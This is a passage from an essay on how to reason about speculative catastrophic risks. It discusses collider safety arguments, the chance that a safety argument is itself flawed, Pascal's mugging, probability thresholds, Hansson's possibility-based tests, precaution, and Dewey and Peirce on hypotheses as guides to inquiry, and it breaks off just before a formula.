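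According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety review relied on black hole evaporation, while the 2008 review relied almost entirely on cosmic rays. A CERN committee then described the new work as "proof" that the LHC was safe.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* is about how much confidence such a proof deserves. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the argument might rest on a false theory, apply a good theory badly or contain an arithmetic mistake.

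Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is almost exactly one in a billion. The second term is the product of the two one-in-a-thousand chances, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

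Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the total would hardly change. If they proved that a catastrophe was impossible, P(X | A) would be zero and the total would still be one in a million. Checking the argument, or finding a second, independent one, could reduce the risk much more.

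The correction matters mainly for very low estimates. If a report puts the risk at 10 per cent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw makes almost no difference.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use several historical error rates to estimate how often arguments are flawed:

- Journals formally retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
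- About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it.

None of these rates comes from collider physics. A rounding error rarely overturns a paper's conclusion, and physicists assessing a catastrophe have more time to check their calculations than a nurse on a busy ward. But physicists have made serious mistakes even when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

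Collider safety arguments have had their own errors, including one about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in the United States. When RHIC had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could be around to observe that their own planet had been destroyed. They used a new argument, based partly on how late the Earth formed, to estimate the risk from colliders at below one in a trillion per year.

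The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the new argument contained a fundamental error too. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first five billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date therefore provides no evidence about most of these catastrophes. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for the decay of empty space, which could wipe out a region before its planets formed.

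In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) studied a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and found a smaller problem in the LHC calculations. Giddings and Mangano had simplified their work by assuming that every black hole had the lowest possible mass, which understated how many the Earth would trap. For the new collider, the same assumption would have left out 30 to 50 per cent of the trapped black holes.

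These examples support the claim that expert safety arguments often contain flaws, but they also suggest that a flaw seldom means danger. Sokolov and Pshirkov's correction changed a count by less than a factor of two, and Kent's objections did not affect physicists' other reasons for thinking colliders are safe. The crucial number is therefore P(X | not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument fails.

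*Probing the Improbable* illustrates this for the LHC. A catastrophe that killed everyone then alive would cause 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), the chance of catastrophe has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, which Ord and colleagues consider generous. The chance of a catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

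That seems too pessimistic about the LHC. If the argument about white dwarfs failed, physicists would still have reasons to expect that the collider would make no black holes, or only ones that evaporate. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million in that case would get a total of one in 10 billion, or less than one expected death. The safety arguments aren't fully independent, because a deep enough mistake about gravity could undermine several at once, but it would take an unusual mistake to make them all wrong in the dangerous direction. The formula is right, but whether it makes the LHC look reckless depends on the chance of a catastrophe if the white dwarf argument fails, which physicists and philosophers can reasonably dispute.

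Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value. Giving the reported risk of one in a billion a weight of 90 per cent, and a risk of one in a million a weight of 10 per cent, still produces an average of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Multiplying a small risk by everyone on Earth

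Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined a calculation that put the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth over ten years below 2 in 100 million. The physicists who produced this bound called it safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by a world population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so Kent concluded that the bound wasn't reassuring by itself. Several physicists rejected this kind of weighing altogether. Alvaro de Rujula, who helped produce the bound, called the multiplication "absurd".

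Kent's argument is stronger. A risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to one expected destruction of the Earth over 50 million decades, or 500 million years. Yet the same physicists had described their bound as showing that RHIC could run safely for that long. Kent also argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people, because people reasonably dislike gambling with very large losses.

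However, the 120 deaths are an upper limit, because the calculation showed only that the risk was no higher than 2 in 100 million. Kent stresses that the risk might be zero. Someone with other good reasons to think RHIC safe could accept Kent's reasoning and still be willing to start it.

### Pascal's mugging

If large enough stakes can make any probability matter, someone can exploit the rule by inventing the stakes. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to kill a thousand people by magic if you refuse. You put the chance the threat is real at one in a trillion, so the expected loss is a billionth of a life, and you refuse. The stranger then raises the threat to a quadrillion people in other worlds. If you still think the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is now 1,000 lives, and the rule seems to require you to pay. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after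 Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a reason to believe in God.

Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and gives two replies. First, in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise a concern, which a stranger in the street lacks. Second, the objection hardly applies to AI, because experts suggest probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. The second reply is fair if those estimates deserve any weight, but it doesn't help with very improbable dangers, such as a collider destroying the Earth.

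Weighing the stakes by their probability offers some protection against a mugger who makes ever larger threats. A larger threat deserves more doubt, since killing a quadrillion people would take far stranger powers than killing a thousand. If multiplying the number of victims by a trillion also makes the threat at least a trillion times less credible, the expected loss doesn't grow. But credibility isn't guaranteed to fall this fast in every case, and a mugger could exploit a single threat for which it doesn't.

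Another reply is that paying might make things worse. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answered that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. In the same way, a stranger with magical powers might punish people who give in to threats. In the threshold, r × p then equals s, and the precaution achieves nothing however large L is.

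Treating opposite risks as cancelling out works well when a scenario gives no reason to favour one action over another, as with simulators whose wishes nobody knows. It works less well when there is a mechanism by which one action could cause the harm. For example, nobody can explain how *failing* to start a collider would create a black hole as well as they can explain how starting it might. And when the stakes are astronomical, even a slight imbalance between the two risks can justify acting, so the risks must cancel almost exactly.

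### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler way to escape the mugger is to treat all probabilities below some limit as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day and didn't normally worry about it. People often do something similar. Kent notes that a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in any given year is comparable to the 2-in-100-million bound for RHIC, and few Americans worry about sharks.

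But small risks add up. The chance of dying on a single short drive is well below Buffon's limit, but wearing a seat belt is still sensible. If airlines ignored every risk below one in a million per flight, they could ignore most causes of crashes, and with about 100,000 commercial flights a day, there could be a crash every ten days.

It is also often unclear what counts as one risk. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and a laboratory plans 1,000 experiments that each have a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe. Each experiment falls below the limit, but together they carry a risk of about one in 2,000. A laboratory could get any programme approved by dividing it into small enough pieces. If the limit applied to the whole programme instead, someone would have to decide whether the programme includes next year's experiments, or those of other laboratories.

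Some people involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at about one in a billion per year. Kent says that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable and many others find it irrational, and agrees with the second group. Everyone alive today will almost certainly die of something within 120 years, but we wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year just because it made little difference to the total number of deaths. Asteroids are also partly avoidable, since we may be able to deflect them.

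A limit still makes sense as a way to save time. Most people can't investigate every threat from strangers, and they have little reason to trust their own estimates below one in a million. They can use the limit to decide what to look into first, and set it aside when a scenario has a plausible mechanism or when many small risks share a cause.

### Where the numbers come from

Critics of this approach often say that the probabilities are invented, and sometimes they are. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the tests would have been called off if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation. The scientists' report on the problem gave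 physical reasons why it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

Price replies that uncertain estimates are unavoidable. NASA's engineers had no large trials of the Shuttle either, and a decision to do nothing also relies on some view of the risk. This is true, but the comparison understates how much more evidence the Shuttle engineers had. They could look at thousands of rocket flights and at damaged seals from the Shuttle's own boosters. There is no comparable record of how often advanced AI systems escape control.

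A forum discussion, *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, shows how much a risk estimate can depend on a guess. One commenter supposed that, on closer study, 99 per cent of vague worries would shrink to a 1 per cent risk and the other 1 per cent would prove certain to kill everyone. The average is about 2 per cent, so on those numbers a vague worry alone wouldn't justify an estimate of 10 per cent. Another commenter replied that perhaps one worry in ten would prove real, which would raise the average to about 11 per cent.

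The size of the loss can be even harder to estimate. Kent compared collider risks with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed at most about a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill around five people. To be equally strict about an accident that kills everyone, society would have to keep the risk below about one in a million billion per year. When Kent also counted the people who might live over the next billion years, the limit became ten million times stricter, entirely because of an ethical judgement about future people.

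One response is to judge the quality of the safety assessment instead of relying on the numbers. Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis on the legal dispute over the LHC, proposes that courts examine an assessment's reliability, including factors such as the people and organisations that produced it. A judge doesn't need to understand black holes to find out whether the assessors worked for the laboratory. *Probing the Improbable* recommends similar checks, including independent calculations and a "red team" of experts assigned to argue that the danger is real. These checks make a hidden flaw less likely, even if nobody can say exactly how much.

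Rough numbers can be enough for a decision. With the $10 million precaution and the $10 billion loss, the threshold is one in 1,000. If informed people's estimates of the risk range from 1 to 20 per cent, they should all buy the precaution. If their estimates range from one in a billion to one in a million, none of them should. But if a reasonable person could put the risk anywhere between one in a million and one in ten, the threshold doesn't settle the decision. Hansson's explorer at the edge of the jungle is in roughly that position.

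## The case for reasoning from possibilities without probabilities

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, argues that anyone deciding about a future technology is in much the same position as the explorer. The main example is nanotechnology, the building of things at the scale of molecules. Some critics feared tiny devices that would control people's minds, or copy themselves until they replaced the human race. Enthusiasts expected cheap solar energy and cures for cancer, and cryonics companies hoped to revive the frozen dead. Nobody knew whether engineers could ever build such devices or what they would look like. Hansson calls this "great uncertainty". Besides lacking probabilities, people in that position may not know what their options are, what could follow from each one, or which experts to trust.

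Hansson thinks that no meaningful probability exists in such cases. Inventing one can also do harm by giving analysts and the people they advise what Hansson calls an illusion of control. They believe they know what the dangers are and how large they are. This can happen even with a working technology. In 1975 the influential WASH-1400 report predicted one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. By the mid-2010s the world's reactors had suffered ten meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,500. Hansson therefore advises engineers to consider installing sprinklers even when the calculated risk of fire is too low to justify them.

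### Why not use a very low probability?

Katzav argues in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that giving a far-fetched danger a very low probability can misstate what people know. A low probability is reasonable for a supervolcanic eruption by 2100, because we know that such eruptions are rare. But researchers don't yet know whether marine ice-cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs at the edge of Antarctica would keep collapsing into the sea, can add much to sea levels by 2100. Their evidence is limited and conflicting, so giving it the same low probability would hide how much the next few years of research might change the estimate. Katzav also rejects using a range of low probabilities, because nobody knows enough to say where the range should end.

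A single probability leaves out how firmly the evidence supports it, but may still be useful. Someone could give both disasters the same odds today and still think that only the ice cliffs are worth another expedition.

Katzav's stronger argument is that computer models may share a fault, so their agreement doesn't necessarily make a result more probable, though climate scientists often treat it as a sign that it does. Around 2010, leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century only when given about ten times as much fresh water as had caused past collapses, according to the best estimates. If 20 models with that fault all show a stable current, their agreement is weak evidence that the current is stable. Katzav prefers possibility theory, in which the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, instead of their sum.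 A result that models show to be possible then remains just possible, however many of them agree.

Dethier, in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, asks whether such methods can replace probabilities. According to Katzav, Dethier points out that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that a probability distribution at least gives some information about extreme outcomes. Katzav answers that the problem is that researchers know the models have serious limitations but can't estimate how these affect the predictions, not that the models are simplified. That is a good reason to distrust some probabilities, but not those based on a long record, such as estimates of how often supervolcanoes erupt.

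### Mere possibility arguments

Without probabilities, people often argue from what could happen. Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument and distinguishes two versions. The negative version is:

1. Doing A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, we should not do A.

The positive version is:

1. Doing A can lead to B.
2. B should happen.
3. Therefore, we should do A.

Nanotechnology can lead to mind control, so we shouldn't develop it. It can also lead to devices that clear blocked arteries, so we should.

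Some of these arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory holds a newly finished pistol to their head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns that it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but the visitor should obviously put it down. Weighing the stakes leads to the same conclusion, because the visitor loses almost nothing by putting the pistol down.

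Hansson contrasts this with tiny devices that would carry drugs to a particular organ. They might have severe toxic effects after years of use. But they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so stopping the research could lead to deaths.

People can invent mere possibility arguments as endlessly as they can invent disaster scenarios. Almost any action, or doing nothing, could start a quarrel that ends in a war. A possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to choose one over another. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against choosing the ones that support a view one already holds.

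Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, gives an example of the second mistake. In 2015, an auditor told the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the responsible minister concluded that this was enough.

### Two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for discarding weak arguments. In the *test of alternative effects*, a critic tries to defeat an argument against A by showing that:

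- if we do A, some good outcome B′ is no less plausible than the bad outcome B; and
- it is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.

One argument against nanotechnology is that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Hansson replies that governments could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The critic could then bring up terrorists, and so on. Hansson doesn't try to settle the dispute, but thinks the test makes both sides examine their assumptions.

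In the *test of alternative causes*, the critic tries to show that:

- if we don't do A, some bad outcome B′ is no less plausible than B would be if we did; and
- it is at least as urgent to prevent B′ as to prevent B.

Rejecting a technology can lead to the same outcome that people feared from it. For example, people worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful new technology might do that, including whatever is funded instead.

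Both tests also apply to arguments from possible benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater, but so might biotechnology, and nobody knows which is more likely to succeed. The hope of cheap fresh water is therefore a reason to fund research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

Hansson's schemas end with the conclusion that we should do A after all or, in the positive case, that we shouldn't. According to a note, if the two outcomes are equally urgent, the original argument merely fails.

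### Testing the fear of self-replicating devices

Hansson mentions self-copying devices but doesn't apply the tests to them. The result would depend on how broadly one states the argument. In a broad version, A is developing any nanotechnology, and B is self-copying devices escaping and destroying life on Earth.

The test of alternative effects requires a good outcome on the same scale as extinction. Nanotechnology might provide one, such as a defence against a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Clearing arteries isn't enough, because extinction is much worse than heart disease. The broad argument fails because the two outcomes are about equally urgent and, since nobody has a design for either device, nobody can say that the defence is less plausible.

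It also fails the test of alternative causes. If society gave up nanotechnology, researchers and money might move to genetic engineering, and an engineered microbe might spread out of control instead. Microbes already copy themselves, so this outcome is at least as plausible as the one originally feared.

In a narrower version of the argument, A is building devices that can copy themselves outdoors from common materials. The plague defence no longer applies, because a factory could make the protective devices without giving them this ability. Outdoor copying might have its own uses, such as clearing up pollution, but they are less urgent than preventing extinction. The narrower argument therefore passes the test of alternative effects.

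The critic could still mention engineered microbes, which would be just as dangerous if nobody built the devices. Under Hansson's version of the test of alternative causes, this is enough to defeat the argument. But building the devices would leave that danger in place and add a second. By the same reasoning, a smoker could dismiss lung cancer because non-smokers have heart attacks. When B′ differs from B, the test should also require that giving up A makes B′ more plausible. Abandoning a whole field of research might meet that condition, but abandoning one design probably wouldn't, so the narrow argument survives both tests.

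In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) considers symmetry arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, because each covers only some of an option's possible effects. They may still be useful as a first step towards a fuller argument.

### Dangers that nobody has described

The tests require someone to say what B is, but people sometimes worry about effects that nobody has thought of yet. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and would eventually replace it. Even if biologists had answered every specific objection, refusing to release the worm wouldn't be irrational. But people can't refuse everything that might have unforeseen effects, so Hansson suggests four informal criteria for when to take unknown dangers seriously.

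- There is an *asymmetry of uncertainty* between the options. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it. Releasing the earthworm is much more uncertain than leaving the soil alone. Hansson considers this criterion necessary but not sufficient.
- The activity is *novel*. Spraying a new substance into the stratosphere is new in a way that building another bridge isn't. Collider energies are less novel than they seem, because cosmic rays reach them too.
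- The effects have *no known limits in space or time*, as with a pesticide that spreads widely and doesn't break down.
- The activity *interferes with a complex system in balance*, such as an ecosystem or the atmosphere, which may never recover from a major disturbance.

A device that copies itself outdoors meets all four criteria. A device that needs an ingredient available only in a factory is just as novel, but its effects are easier to contain.

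One could object that in a chaotic world any small change might be disastrous, so that a new liturgy in the Church of England, for example, might cause an ecological catastrophe in Africa. Hansson answers that, in our experience, ecosystems can withstand some kinds of disturbance and not others. That is a good answer to the liturgy example, but experience is less helpful with a kind of disturbance that no ecosystem has faced.

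He later combined these tools in a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Ask scientists to evaluate them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are, using novelty, limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to choose what to do.

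In hypothetical retrospection, decision-makers imagine each way their choice might turn out and ask whether, looking back, they could defend it given what they knew when they made it. A visitor who pulled the trigger and heard only a click would still have made an indefensible choice. Suppose a regulator allows self-copying devices in sealed factories but bans them outdoors. If the devices later prove harmless, the regulator can defend the delay fairly easily. Allowing them outdoors would be much harder to defend if they then destroyed a forest.

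### The precautionary principle and its price

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur. A very strong version forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe. This version can be contradictory, because banning a technology might lead to catastrophe too.

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that any workable version of precautionary reasoning has to limit the "price of precaution". This includes the cost of research, any risks the research creates and the benefits people miss while they wait. For example, a new crop might need less pesticide but have unknown effects on wildlife. While scientists study those effects, farmers keep using more pesticide on the old crop.

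For most products, institutions can decide when to stop investigating the risks. Drug regulators set standards of evidence in advance, and people accept these as good enough even if nobody can prove that they are exactly right. Munthe thinks stopping is much harder to justify for existential risks, by which he means vague possibilities of losing everything, or almost everything, of value. However much we have already spent on investigating such a risk, the harm seems great enough to justify spending more, so each risk would use up all available resources.

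Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager and asks why people who worry about existential risks don't all attend Mass, in case hell is real. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that religious claims have much weaker support than these risks. Munthe objects that this reply relies on a minimum standard of evidence, which someone would have to justify, and that justifying it brings back the original question of how much to spend on finding out.

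Hansson's tests provide part of an answer. The wager cancels out like the mugger's threat because, without evidence either way, a god might just as easily punish people for attending Mass. The narrow argument about self-copying devices doesn't cancel out this way. But the tests don't settle how much to spend on a danger, so Munthe's problem remains for the few scenarios that pass.

Munthe suggests two ways to limit the spending. The first is to look for an option that is good enough. Suppose the options range from using a technology immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If a moderate amount of research would be good enough, doing far more is hard to justify. Patients who have no treatment should therefore accept a new drug on less evidence than patients who have a decent one. He admits that nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough when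 the possible harm is extinction.

The second way is to agree on stopping points before starting. Munthe thinks people are reluctant to begin an open-ended project and, once they begin, find reasons never to finish. Stopping points help with both problems, even if their exact position is somewhat arbitrary. He finds this idea slightly more promising. It works well for limiting research but doesn't settle what to do next. If scientists study self-copying devices for five years and learn nothing, the devices are no safer than before.

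### Verified, articulated and refuted possibilities

Hansson's tests don't distinguish between kinds of possibility, but some possibilities have better support than others. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that forecasters should distinguish several types. As the climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) explains, Betz calls something possible if it is consistent with what we already know. Scientists have *verified* a possibility when they have shown that it is consistent with this knowledge, though it may never happen. They have *refuted* it when they have shown that it conflicts with this knowledge. A *merely articulated* possibility is one that someone has proposed but nobody has verified or refuted.

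Bacteria verify that very small things can copy themselves outdoors. The idea that an artificial device could outcompete all living things is merely articulated.

Betz warns against ignoring the middle group, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did in 2001 when it based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on computer models. The panel had verified a range of outcomes, but the models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so it had no grounds for treating a larger rise as impossible. It later added upper limits that didn't depend on the models alone. Betz also warns against the opposite shortcut of declaring a danger impossible because scientists have refuted every version described so far, since there may be others nobody has thought to describe.

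The classification doesn't tell planners what to do, and Betz acknowledges that it makes standard decision rules harder to apply. If planners prepare only for verified possibilities, they may repeat the mistake about sea levels. If they prepare for every possibility that nobody has refuted, the worst case is limited only by what people can imagine. The classification is more useful for planning research, because it shows which possibilities scientists still need to verify or refute.

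### Is plausibility just probability under another name?

Both of Hansson's tests depend on whether one outcome is "not less plausible" than another. That sounds like a comparison of probabilities, which Hansson says we don't have.

Hansson anticipates this objection. The condition holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B or if nobody can tell which is more plausible, so people can apply the tests without measuring plausibility. The condition is meant to stop them from arguing from mere possibilities when they have evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other.

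This is a good answer up to a point. People can often tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what either weighs, and Hansson requires even less. But the answer makes the tests easy to abuse. The less critics know, the more outcomes they will be unable to tell apart, so a badly informed critic could cancel almost any warning. Scientific evaluation therefore needs to come before the tests, as it does in the five-step procedure.

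Hansson's answer also leaves many decisions unresolved. If B′ is slightly less plausible than B but far more urgent, the test gives no result. To go further, someone has to decide how much extra urgency makes up for a given loss of plausibility, usually by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

Decision theorists do have rules that avoid probabilities, but something similar tends to come back in. In one that Betz describes, the Hurwicz criterion, the decision-maker chooses a number β between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

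β × value of the best case + (1 − β) × value of the worst case

Suppose a device would be worth 10 at best and −100 at worst, and doing without it is worth 0. The device scores above 0 only if β is greater than about 0.91. β measures the decision-maker's optimism instead of the evidence, but it affects the result as a probability would. It is also harder to criticise than a probability, because no evidence could show that it is wrong.

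The philosopher Alfred Nordmann also argues that "plausible" has no clear meaning. The problem is worse for scenarios about the future, because people have to judge what would be plausible in a world that is itself only more or less plausible. For example, someone who worries that employers will secretly read workers' minds has to imagine that mind-reading devices exist and then guess how employers would behave.

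### Hansson's criticism of speculative ethics

In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson complains that ethicists spend too much time on unrealistic scenarios such as mind reading by brain implant. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes, and extending the method to psychiatric conditions might change patients' personalities. Hansson thinks speculative scenarios do harm in applied ethics when they draw attention away from problems like this one.

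He also shows how to dismiss a mere possibility with evidence. Some activists say that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism, a claim that goes back to a 1998 article based on falsified data. Scientists can't prove that it never does, but they have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism. It is also possible, in the same weak sense, that the vaccine protects against autism, so the argument also fails the test of alternative effects. Many speculative risks don't allow such a clear answer, because we have only one Earth and can't compare what happens with and without a dangerous device.

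Hansson's other concern is that precautions are hard to remove. In July 1974, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They lifted the pause in February 1975, after agreeing on safeguards, and Hansson thinks the evidence since then overwhelmingly supports their decision. Yet some activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects.

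In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who had sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary. Quite a few countries shortened it to 12 months, but many others still had the lifelong rule when Hansson wrote in 2020. The biologists, by contrast, had treated their pause as temporary from the beginning. A review date in the original blood rules might have made governments reconsider them sooner, which gives some support to Munthe's idea of agreeing on stopping points in advance.

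## The case for treating a hypothesis as a guide to inquiry

Betz's classification and Munthe's stopping points are most useful for planning research. Some philosophers think research should be the main response to a speculative scenario. They want scientists to work out what must be true for the harm to happen and then look for signs of it, whether or not anyone believes the scenario.

This proposal has a radical and a moderate version. The American philosopher John Dewey defended the radical one in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938). He held that a hypothesis still under investigation is a tool, and like other tools it is neither true nor false. In the moderate version, a hypothesis is true or false like any other claim, but people can work on it without believing it.

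### Dewey's tools

Dewey used the word "logic" for the theory of inquiry. Brown, in *John Dewey's Logic of Science*, describes this theory as the core of Dewey's philosophy of science. An inquiry starts when something puzzles people and ends when they reach a judgement that settles the matter. The propositions they put forward along the way are, in a phrase from the *Logic* that Welchman quotes, "intermediary means or instruments".

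Henne (2023), in *John Dewey*, illustrates this with a doctor and a sick patient. The propositions that the patient is jaundiced and has recently been in Angola give the doctor evidence. "This patient has malaria" suggests the next step, a blood test. Dewey held that none of these propositions is true or false during the inquiry. He described them as means, which are "effective or ineffective; pertinent or irrelevant; wasteful or economical". In his view, only the judgement that ends the inquiry can be true. A proposition that serves as evidence in one inquiry could be the final judgement in another. If the doctor suspected the patient of faking jaundice with make-up, "This patient has jaundice" would be the conclusion to establish, and it could be true.

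In *Propositions, truth values, and technology in John Dewey's theory of inquiry*, Hickman (2015) describes Dewey's propositions as proposals that investigators try out and keep if they help.

By this standard, the idea that the Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole that destroys the Earth was a good tool. It led physicists to study white dwarfs and neutron stars, which gave them better evidence that the collider was safe. Dewey thought many rejected hypotheses had been useful in this way, and wrote that a "poor tool is often better than none at all".

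### Russell's objection

Bertrand Russell criticised the *Logic* in a 1939 volume of essays on Dewey. *Dewey's Logic* (Hickman, 2022) recounts Russell's complaint that Dewey had abandoned truth, because one inquiry leads to another without end and nobody ever arrives at anything finally true. Russell also thought that, on Dewey's principles, people could fully know nothing except the ultimate result of inquiry.

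Dewey's answer to the first complaint is that inquiries do end. A doctor who has identified malaria and cured the patient has no reason to keep investigating unless something new happens. In a 1941 article, Dewey also denied having replaced truth with "warranted assertibility", a term for what a successful inquiry entitles people to say. He was using the term to explain what true belief is, and compared a true belief to a key that fits its lock.

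The answer leaves a problem that matters for risk. Suppose Clifford's shipowner had paid for a thorough inspection, the inspectors had missed a crack deep inside a timber, and the ship had sunk. Most people would say that "the ship is sound" was well supported but false all along. That is hard to say if truth is whatever a successful inquiry warrants, which is how Henne reads Dewey. We would have to say either that the claim was true on the day of the inspection and became false later, or that the inspection only seemed successful. Henne notes that other scholars deny that Dewey defined truth this way.

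In 1951 the philosopher Marcus Singer raised a more technical objection. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so if premises are only effective or ineffective, it is unclear what makes an argument valid. Hickman replies that Dewey was studying how people investigate, which is a wider subject than formal logic. Dewey also allowed that treating every proposition as true or false might do no harm within formal logic.

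But investigators need valid arguments too. Physicists reached the white dwarf argument by asking what else would be *true* if the black hole hypothesis were true. Dewey can call this reasoning a useful operation, but it is useful only because it is valid.

### Was Dewey an instrumentalist?

Dewey coined the word "instrumentalism", but philosophers of science now mostly use it for a different view. The physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem thought that theories about unobservable things, such as atoms, were tools for organising and predicting observations. Someone who applied that view to speculative risks might regard a runaway reaction as a useful fiction.

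Henne concludes that Dewey was an instrumentalist of another kind. Dewey compared every proposition to a tool, including those about patients and tables, but never concluded that tables or atoms don't exist. Hickman similarly calls Dewey's view "technological", because it treats both the number two and a hammer as things people developed to do certain jobs. On both readings, Dewey gives no support to the idea that a danger under investigation is merely a fiction. An inquiry that starts with a tool can end with knowledge of what exists, as when a doctor uses the malaria hypothesis as a tool and finds malaria parasites in the patient's blood.

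### Peirce on choosing what to test

The moderate version goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded the pragmatist tradition to which Dewey belonged. Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning that starts from a surprising fact. If a hypothesis would make that fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, if a ship takes on water in calm weather, a cracked timber would explain the leak, so there is reason to suspect one.

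Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, draws on Peirce to argue that a hypothesis's explanatory power is mainly a reason to investigate it, not to accept it. For example, a loose seam would explain water in a ship, but other causes could explain it just as well, so the sensible response is to inspect the hull.

In an 1898 lecture, Peirce gave a rule that he thought should be written on every wall of the city of philosophy: "Do not block the way of inquiry." One way to block it is to declare something unknowable, as the philosopher Auguste Comte did in 1835 with the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light. Peirce's rule counts against calling a speculative risk untestable merely because nobody has thought of a test.

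But nobody can investigate everything. In a passage that Duerr and Fischer quote, Peirce complained that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes time, energy and money. The argument for rejecting claims by default starts from the same observation, but Peirce concluded that scientists need to decide what to test first. He called this the economy of research. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (King, 2025) cites the philosopher Daniel McKaughan's reading of Peirce, on which a hypothesis deserves high priority if testing it would be easy, interesting and informative, even if the hypothesis is unlikely to be true.

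### An unlikely hypothesis can come first

Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, expresses Peirce's idea as a formula:

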